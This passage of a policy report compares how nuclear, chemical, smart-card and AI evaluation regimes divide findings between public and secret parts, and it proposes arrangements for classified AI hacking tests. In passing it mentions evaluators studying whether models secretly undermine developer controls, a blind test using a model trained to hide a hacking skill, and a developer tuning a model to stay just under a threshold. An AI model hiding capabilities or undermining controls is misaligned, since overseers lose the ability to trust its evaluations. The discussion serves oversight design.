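The original arrangement covered assurance levels 1 to 4. A revision ratified on 8 September 2014 lowered the general limit to level 2, as BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains. Members accept more demanding checks only if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that experts from several countries wrote together. A smaller European group accepted much higher levels for smart cards and similar devices.

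| Use of the certificate | What other members agreed to accept |
|---|---|
| Most products, 2000 to 2014 | Levels 1 to 4 |
| Most products since 2014 | Levels 1 and 2, or the checks in a collaborative profile |
| Smart cards, within the European group | Up to level 7, from a few approved countries |
| Systems protecting classified information | Each state may refuse any certificate |

Germany certified Infineon's security chip at level 6. For the chip's later certificates, the worldwide arrangement required other members to accept only the checks up to level 2. They did not have to accept the higher-level checks, which matter most where a mistake would do the most damage.

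Distrust is only part of the reason recognition is limited. At low levels of evaluation, a laboratory mostly works through a list of checks, and two competent laboratories should get the same result. At high levels, it studies the source code and invents attacks, so the result depends much more on the skill of particular people. The United States had already moved towards shared profiles because it found higher-level evaluations slow and hard to compare. Secrecy also limits recognition. A government may not want to tell 30 others which attacks its experts know, and a manufacturer may refuse to show its source code abroad. Under the Common Criteria, each state judges the strength of ciphers for itself.

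The European exception suggests that allies can rely on each other for demanding tests if the group is small and its experts work together regularly. But EUCLEAK showed that even this group could miss the same flaw for years.

### Nuclear inspectors and published conclusions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these states declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors count and weigh it, take samples, and leave cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved it between visits.

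The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute forbids its staff to reveal industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn on the job. The agency publishes a yearly statement of its conclusions. For many states, it concludes only that the nuclear material they declared stayed in peaceful use. For states that have accepted wider inspections, it can conclude that all their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The agency's governing board receives much more detail, and its confidential reports on Iran have often reached journalists within hours.

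The International Atomic Energy Agency's yearly safeguards statement leaves out much of the uncertainty behind its conclusions. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1 percent measurement error there would be 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the plutonium accounts alone, and also use cameras and continuous monitoring. Someone who reads only the statement can't tell how much of the agency's confidence comes from each.

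Iraq exposed a bigger weakness, because inspectors were normally allowed to check only the material a state had declared. In the 1980s they visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre about twice a year and found all the declared material in place. Those findings were correct, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to declare more and let inspectors into more places. Inspectors also began to wipe surfaces with cloths to look for traces of uranium and plutonium.

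### Chemical inspectors and blind tests

A state may also fear that inspectors are spies. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses this fear through managed access, which lets the inspected state cover equipment, switch off computers, lock away papers, and have inspectors pick at random which rooms to enter. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

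Managed access matters most in challenge inspections, where one member demands to visit a suspicious site in another. No member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the compromise would work against a state with something to hide.

The convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a well-tested way to keep any single laboratory from deciding the result. Inspectors split each sample and send the parts to at least two laboratories in different countries. They also send control samples, some clean and some containing a chemical the OPCW added. The laboratories don't know which samples are real.

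To qualify for this work, a laboratory has to pass regular blind tests. The OPCW sends it samples containing unnamed chemicals and grades its report. The laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its last three tests. If it reports a relevant chemical that isn't there, it fails the test.

After the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, the OPCW took its own samples and confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. It left the chemical's name out of the public summary and gave it to member states in a confidential report. Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a different chemical agent, and suggested that the OPCW had hidden this. The OPCW then had to explain that a chemical used to make BZ had been in one of its control samples. Lavrov had made this safeguard look like evidence of fraud, which was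 easier because the public couldn't see the full report.

Laboratories also can't analyse samples that nobody collects. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and by mid-2014 other countries had removed all the chemical weapons it had declared. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. Syria's declaration, like Iraq's, had been incomplete.

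### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Inspectors would have an even harder job if a treaty required states to dismantle nuclear warheads, because they would need to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how it worked. In 1967 the US government tested this with a mixture of real weapons and fakes. When it gave the inspectors more access, they got better at spotting fakes but also saw more secret design details.

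An information barrier is meant to avoid this trade-off. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, and a computer inside a sealed box compares the measurements with criteria that both sides have agreed on. The inspectors see only a light that shows whether the measurements meet the criteria. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007. Norway was a useful partner because it has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it make any. In a 2009 exercise, the Norwegians played the nuclear state and the British played the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium.

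The host worries that the box records secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. They can design it together, but they still have to make sure nobody alters it afterwards. One solution is for the host to supply ten identical boxes. The inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host rigs one box, there is only a 10 percent chance that the inspectors will use it. If the host rigs two or more, the inspectors will always take at least one of them apart. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise a rigged box, which is hard with modern computer chips.

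No treaty has used an information barrier on warheads, so there is no record of one failing in service. But spies have rigged sealed security devices before. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and arranged for many of the machines to produce codes the agencies could break. Most of the buyers never found out, even though they had the machines for decades. Journalists revealed the full story only in 2020.

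Even a box that works correctly will pass a mere lump of plutonium if it checks only for the right kind of plutonium. Inspectors can instead compare each object with a warhead that everyone accepts as real. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to do this without recording any secrets. Suppose a real warhead would produce 700 counts in a particular detector. The host secretly loads that detector with 300 counts beforehand, so that the total comes to 1,000. It loads every other detector with whatever number will also bring the total to 1,000, so a genuine warhead gives the same reading everywhere, apart from random noise. A fake that produced 600 counts in the first detector would bring it to only 900.

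The host can't adjust the loading to suit a fake, because the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on the accepted warhead and which on the object they are testing. But the method depends on first finding a warhead that is certainly real. Inspectors might choose one from a missile on active duty, since a state is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes.

### Joint tests by AI institutes

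AI has an international network of government institutes, but it is much younger than these schemes and doesn't certify anything. Its members have published three joint testing exercises.

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that American, British and Singaporean teams got different scores when they tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public questions in late 2024.

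| Tester | School mathematics (percent correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics was far too large to be chance, since the American and British margins of error were about half a point. The teams shared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had used different limits on answer length and different methods of extracting the final number. Singapore's score rose by more than six points once they fixed these differences.

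The reading scores differed because the American team had spent longer improving its instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step. None of the three scores was wrong. But if the threshold for calling a model dangerous had been 80, only the American team would have reported a danger. If the test had been classified, an ally that received only the verdict couldn't have found out why the teams disagreed.

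Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu.

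The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the organisers were more interested in how to test agents than in the models' scores. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and they disagreed with human reviewers about 23 and 28 percent of the time. In most languages the AI judges were too lenient.

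The other part covered hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. Even on a fairly harmless subject, the institutes published the method and the scores but identified the models only by letters.

Taking part in a joint test doesn't mean an institute could run the test itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each institute did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya designed new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model in any exercise. There is no record that Canada ran one either, and Canada is wealthy, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge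 that the reports may leave out some of the work, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles.

The division of labour had a practical drawback. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could have noticed the problem in Kiswahili sooner than anyone else, but they were using scoring tools that Singapore had built.

### The network in late 2026

The United States helped lead the first exercise but was not among the listed participants in the next two. It is still a member of the network and hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The network then took a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. In February 2026 CAISI said it would use the network to "advocate for U.S.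 interests" as well as for good measurement.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the ten members met again in Seoul in July and completed their first joint guidance on how to run evaluations. The guidance covers many of the areas where the first exercise had gone wrong, such as settings, scoring and how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

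The network's member institutes have published no agreement to accept one another's results and have nothing like shadow certification, though the joint exercises gave them some idea of how their colleagues work. The network's rules for sharing secrets are also at an early stage. In a blog post for the network, the Canadian institute suggests that evaluators could securely send methods for defeating a model's safeguards to its developer or to member institutes without publishing them (ISED, *What information should AI evaluators share?*). Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, had proposed that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

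### Allied dependence on the United States

Britain has the strongest testing institute outside the United States, but the models it most wants to test are American. In September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

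The administration had changed its mind by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer American stance on international safety work. A month later, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and published the results. Without the reversal, Britain might have had to wait for the launch or rely on an American assessment it had no right to see.

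The classified threshold for covered models makes this dependence worse. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that governments can have good reasons to examine a model early, but objects that outsiders cannot see the American criteria. It contrasts them with the European Union's AI Act, which sets out publicly when the EU's AI Office may demand information or test a model. But developers are reluctant to show the Office their models because it could penalise them.

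RUSI also expects sudden cut-offs like the one in June to push other countries to build their own models or use open Chinese ones. If that happens, American officials will have less influence over the models their allies use, and the secret US threshold will cover a smaller share of the risk.

### What rivals might share

Chinese and Western researchers have at least discussed which safety work they could share. The Singapore Consensus had contributors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though they did not speak for their employers. Song and colleagues compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash hurts them both.

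They suggest that competitors might want to share some verification methods, risk management standards and risk evaluations. Their first example is carefully defined risk thresholds, which the United States classified a year later. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because a government could tell a rival which abilities it considers dangerous without revealing the pass mark on its own test. The American government has not publicly done this so far.

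### Which methods suit AI models

Nuclear-style inspection suits the computers that train AI better than it suits the models. Training a large model takes a huge data centre and specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would grow out of the institutes' network and eventually inspect data centres. Belfield notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making the chips, whereas every controlled nuclear item has at least six manufacturers. But a trained model fits on a few disks, and copying it leaves no radioactive trace. Inspectors could confirm everything a state declared and still miss a stolen or secret model, as they missed Iraq's enrichment programme.

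For allies, the OPCW's network of laboratories is probably the best example to follow. Chemists have to divide a small sample, but a developer can give several institutes identical copies of an AI model, or equal access to one copy. The allies could also test their institutes blind. An organiser would send each institute several models, including one trained to hide a hacking skill, and see which institutes found the skill and which reported one that wasn't there. An institute that passed regularly would deserve more trust than one that had only signed an agreement. The main obstacle is the risk of theft, which grows with every institute that holds a copy.

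Rivals would need something closer to an information barrier. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing must protect both sides' secrets, and that current methods protect the evaluator's especially badly. In principle, the two sides could run the test inside a sealed computer they had both inspected and release only the verdict.

They would have to limit how often anyone could use it, because each yes-or-no answer reveals a little and the answers add up. If an evaluator could ask whether a whole-number score between 0 and 100 was above any number it chose, seven answers would be enough to find the score, since they can distinguish 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. The American threshold could be weakened in the same way. A developer may ask the government whether a model counts as covered, so one that asked about several increasingly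 capable versions could work out roughly where the threshold was.

The sealed computer would also need chips that both sides trusted. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and a Chinese official who remembered Crypto AG might reasonably refuse to rely on them. An American official would have the same concern about Chinese chips.

Even a perfect test would not show whether customers of a closed model get the version that passed. A chip could sign a statement identifying the model it is running, but the statement would also have to cover the instructions, safeguards and tools around the model. No government or company yet offers foreign states a proof of this kind that they could check without trusting the developer or the chip's maker.

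Until one exists, evaluators could pose as ordinary customers and compare the answers they get with those of the tested model. If a company secretly gave a different model to 5 percent of its customers, 60 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of reaching it at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The evaluators would still have to recognise the different model from its answers, without the company recognising them. These checks would also miss a more dangerous version that the company gave only to its own government.

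## How an AI evaluation could be divided between public and secret parts

Governments and companies have divided secret tests in very different ways. Ten of them compare as follows.

| Case | Who controls the evaluator | Main way to game it | Can other states rely on it? | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US classified cyber tests | NSA and other agencies | Submit versions until one falls below the threshold | Only on trust | Outsiders can't find errors in the test |
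| Partly published AI tests | Governments and companies, often jointly | Use easy prompts or weak comparisons | Partly, if the method and scores are public | Outsiders can't repeat most tests |
| Private AI benchmarks | Research groups, some with developers' money | Tune to the questions; publish the best score | Partly, since scores are public | Faulty questions survive for months |
| Orange Book | NSA | Little known; delay was the main fault | Europe built its own scheme | Little, since the government was also the user |
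| Common Criteria | Private laboratories that makers pay | Pick a lenient laboratory; narrow the test | Yes, mostly at low levels | Buyers can't see why a laboratory dismissed a flaw |
| Huawei centre | Huawei, under GCHQ's supervision | Show the centre different code | Only through its public reports | Customers don't know what it tested |
| Ciphers | NIST, with the NSA's advice | Choose constants that hide a back door | Only if they can check the constants | Other designers repeat old mistakes |
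| Pentagon weapons tests | A director independent of the buyers | Use the fast track to avoid oversight | Not their purpose | Voters can't see faults |
| Nuclear stockpile | Laboratories that depend on the NNSA | Exaggerate the need for new work | Not its purpose | Officials can put off repairs |
| Treaty inspections | International agencies | Declare only part of a programme | Yes, that is their purpose | The public can't tell how sure inspectors are |

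None of these evaluators is fully independent of people with a stake in the result. The Pentagon's director has the most independence in law, but the Defense Secretary controls the office's staff and money. In nearly every case, the evaluator had a good reason to hide something, usually the test items or the details of a flaw. The reasons for hiding the rules, the number of tests or the laboratory's name were much weaker.

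How much harm secrecy does depends largely on who suffers from a mistake. Under the Orange Book, the evaluator and the user had the same interests. The American AI tests are more like the tests of British card terminals, because the hospitals and power companies that would suffer from a bad test can't read it.

### Outside assessors for the NSA

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a large part in setting the classified threshold and, on the most common reading, lets the agency's director decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors.

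It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and non-profit organisations run these centres, which work mainly for the government. The candidates include MITRE, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't need AI companies' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP.

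This would avoid the main weakness of the Common Criteria, since a developer could neither choose nor pay its assessor. It would do less to make the assessors independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The centres already work for the agencies that run the tests. The Federation of American Scientists counts this as an advantage, but it also gives the centres a reason not to contradict those agencies. A centre that thought the NSA's benchmark was faulty would presumably worry about losing work if it said so, because the Pentagon abruptly ended the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for its weapons testers in 2025.

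A fixed-term contract paid for by another department would help the evaluator, as would a right to send findings to Congress unchanged, like the one the Pentagon's weapons testers have.

The proposal would also take time and money, though the Federation considers this manageable. Developers would lose no time if the assessor examined the benchmark once, before any model was tested on it, but checking the verdict on every model would use up part of the 30-day review.

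The Federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organisation does, such as running a regional power grid. The government withheld its partner lists partly to protect confidential customer information, but criteria would not name anyone. Attackers could use the criteria to guess who qualified, though they can already find out who runs a power grid. IBBIS offers some support for this idea, since it tells biologists what they must show to get the DNA-screening data and then decides each request privately.

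### Public rules for a secret test

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI policy, accepts that the government may review powerful models before release and keep its hacking tests classified. But De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it. Export controls have long worked this way, with the government publishing limits on encryption key lengths and computer performance while keeping its assessment methods secret.

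The simplest public screen for AI is the amount of computing used in training. An earlier US federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's is 10²⁵. A developer knows this figure in advance, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a general model and another 5 × 10²⁴ to make it good at hacking. The total is 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below the earlier US threshold, even though the second stage may have created most of the danger. De Mooy therefore wants the government to combine any computing threshold with tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training.

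De Mooy also proposes letting a developer release its model when the 30-day review ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would give officials a reason to finish on time, but they might have to act on incomplete evidence if they found something alarming just before the deadline. The Drell panel on nuclear weapons wanted the opposite rule, under which a weapon's supporters would have to prove it safe. That rule suits a warhead, which can kill thousands of people in an accident. It is harder to justify for an AI model because nobody yet knows how to prove one safe, but the argument for it becomes stronger as models get better at breaking into networks.

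A developer that disagreed with a decision would get written reasons, with only narrow redactions, and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Congress would get an unclassified summary. The yearly figures would take little work to compile and would reveal almost nothing about how to attack a network.

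The experience of the Pentagon's weapons testers shows that reporting to Congress can work for decades, but also that officials can easily withhold the reports from the public. British ministers stopped publishing the Huawei reports without changing any law. Under De Mooy's proposal, the reviewing body would have to notify Congress or an inspector general of missed reports, and repeated failures would force Congress to decide whether to renew the system. The threat of losing the review would work only if officials valued it.

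De Mooy points to two proposed laws that could fill some of the gaps. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits, security tests and more disclosure for advanced models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it received a report of a serious incident. Audits could show whether a company had followed its own rules, but they can be too narrow. Ernst & Young's audits of the Huawei centre, for example, did not cover technical competence.

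The order also appears to give independent evaluators no role, Rosen and O'Brien say in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of staff comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their colleague Theo Bearman doubts that government testers alone can keep up with new models and wants standards for giving qualified outsiders access. O'Brien suggests a reserve of experts who already have security clearances and could help in an emergency. This would avoid delays like those at the Huawei centre, where checks usually took six months, but the government would have to pay to keep the clearances current.

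Bearman also wants outside evaluators to have longer access before release, because some have had too little time to reach firm conclusions. Developers would probably resist this more than any of the other proposals. O'Brien points out that a company may keep its most capable model for its own use and never release it. A review that begins when a company prepares for release would miss that model.

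### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders can already examine unreleased models. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for another organisation. Most of these evaluators study whether models behave as their developers intend, not how well the models can hack. Their agreements are still useful examples of how to divide sensitive findings.

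Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. Six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, now have a level of access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions within categories set in advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories.

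The redactions can be extensive. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. These terms seem broader than the ones Anthropic announced in October, and may come from a separate agreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had and hadn't been able to discuss.

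METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

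The public statement was defensible because the private report also said that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it didn't make clear enough how close the figure was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned this only because an outsider had seen both versions and could publish a disagreement.

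On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that they can publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, with details that vary by agreement.

| Company's power | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
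|---|---|---|---|
| Redact | Can require it, within set categories | Can request it for confidential information | Can request it for any non-public information |
| Delay | None in the reported terms | Can request it | Can request it |
| Veto | None over findings | Can block some information from staff | No results on internal-only models |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models might secretly undermine their developers' controls. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

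Transluce's six-week project has a stricter limit. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. This is a little like the rule that Congress must receive the weapons testers' findings unchanged. But unlike Congress, which is outside the Pentagon, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. The staff Transluce sends also need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any extra access they request.

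METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to advise OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessor groups seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access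 During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers think the limits could leave Apollo without a definite finding. An inconclusive report would still be useful if Apollo explained which missing evidence had prevented a conclusion.

Evaluators also differ in how they are funded. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI except to cover computing, equipment and desks. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. However, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The history of the Common Criteria suggests that Anthropic is right. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled funding system and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

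If embedded evaluators took on classified hacking tests, the company could redact findings that might help its competitors, and the government could redact findings that might help an enemy. The evaluators should at least be able to say which of the two made each redaction.

### How many reviewers a test needs

The case for publishing depends partly on how many people would look for mistakes. Suppose a test contains one serious error, such as a task that rejects a correct answer. If n reviewers each have an independent chance p of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is

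1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If thirty outside groups each had a 10 percent chance of finding the error, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. Two cleared teams might each do better because they have more information. If each had a 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one would find the error is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. Even seven of the outside groups would have a slightly better chance than that.

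These figures assume that reviewers succeed or fail independently of one another. In practice, reviewers often share training and tools. Suppose half of all errors are of a kind that no reviewer would notice. To keep its average at 10 percent, each outside group must then have a 20 percent chance of finding any one of the other errors. Together, the thirty groups' chance of finding a given error is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8³⁰), or about 50 percent.

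| Assumption | 30 outside groups | Two cleared teams |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers search independently | 96% | 51% |
| Nobody can notice half of the errors | 50% | 42% |
| Reviewers in the same column all notice the same errors | 10% | 30% |

Thirty groups that think alike can therefore be less likely to find the error than two well-informed teams. Outsiders are also less useful if they can't use the model or the test network. If this cut each group's chance to 2 percent, thirty independent groups would have a 45 percent chance between them, a little less than the cleared teams. Both approaches can be used together, and under the original assumptions the thirty groups and two teams would have a 98 percent chance of finding the error.

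Attackers read publications too. If ten criminal groups studied a published record of a break-in, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of finding a flaw it could use, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 65 percent. But a criminal gains little from learning that a task was badly scored. The case for publishing the method and some of the tasks is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing a working attack.

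How well people understand what they are testing also matters. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if the public has to rely on opaque judgement. The paper is about the risk that humans lose control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement. The argument is somewhat weaker for hacking tests because they have clearer outcomes, such as whether a model reached the grid controls. But people can still disagree about whether the test network was realistic and how many successes should count as dangerous.

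### Dividing one cyber test among its readers

The invented power-network test from the beginning shows how a division might work. The model succeeded in four of ten attempts, one more than it needed to cross the threshold, and found an unknown flaw in a real remote-access program. The institute could divide the evaluation like this:

| Part | Public | Developer | Cleared reviewer | Ally | When secrecy ends |
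|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A generic criminal gang | Same as public | Full intelligence | What the source agency permits | When disclosure no longer endangers the source |
| Test items | Size of the network and a sample barrier | Same as public | Everything, with a working copy | Supervised use of the network | When the institute retires the network |
| Method | Attempts, time limit, tools and safeguards | Exact model settings too | Everything | Exact model settings too | Mostly public from the start |
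| Score | Four of ten, with a margin of error | A summary of each attempt too | Complete records | A summary of each attempt too | Score public at release; records with the network |
| Threshold | Three of ten | Same as public | Reasons for choosing it too | Same as public | Public from the start |
| Verdict | Vetted customers only | Same, earlier and with reasons | Draft and final versions | Same, when the developer gets it | At release, or after 30 days |
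| Weakness | That the test found a flaw | General type of attack | Full details | How to reduce the danger | After repair, normally within 90 days |

Whether to publish the threshold is the most debatable choice, because the US government classifies its own. But if the institute published scores and verdicts, people would soon work out the threshold anyway, for example by seeing a model with two successes pass and a model with three fail. A developer could try to train its model to succeed only twice, but this would be difficult without the network to practise on. The institute could make it harder by choosing the version to test, recording every attempt and keeping a second network in reserve. A foreign government would learn what level of attack worried the institute, but this seems acceptable because a published threshold would let honest developers plan.

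The developer also shouldn't get the complete records at first, because it could use them to reconstruct the network. To withhold them, the institute would have to run the model on its own computers, and the developer would have to trust the institute not to lose the model. If the developer refused, the institute could test the model at the developer's site under supervision, but should assume that the developer had seen the test.

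The cleared reviewer would need to be able to repeat the test as well as read about it. Ten attempts of up to 48 hours each would take up to 20 days in sequence, or two days on ten copies of the network, so a second team could finish within the 30-day review. The public report would include a statement from this team, as STREAM recommends, on whether the secret details supported the verdict and whether any member disagreed. The team would need money from outside the institute and the right to publish without its permission, for the same reasons JASON does. The developer could ask the institute to remove trade secrets from the report, but not the score or the verdict.

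The maker of the remote-access program has to learn about the flaw before any of these readers except the cleared reviewer. The institute should tell the maker within a day or two, even if an intelligence agency would prefer to use the flaw. The ally has the same program in its power stations, so it needs immediate advice on protecting them, such as disconnecting the program from the internet. The technical details could wait until the maker had a repair, because each additional reader might leak the flaw or use it for spying.

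Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Power companies may need longer because they can't easily switch off their equipment to install an update. An official outside both the institute and the intelligence agencies could extend the limit, giving written reasons and setting a new date.

The test network's secrecy should have an end date too. Under the White House's 2009 order on classification, officials who classify something must set a date or event that ends its secrecy. If they can't identify an earlier one, the usual limit is ten years, which is far too long for a test of AI. OpenAI's July model failed every attempt on Britain's hardest network, and its November model succeeded every time. Once the best models always succeed on a network, it can't be used to compare them, and the institute could retire it and publish the tasks and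 records. It would first have to remove anything that revealed a real power company's layout or an unfixed flaw. The intelligence about the gang might have to stay secret for much longer, but the institute could keep it in a separate file so that it didn't delay publication of the rest.
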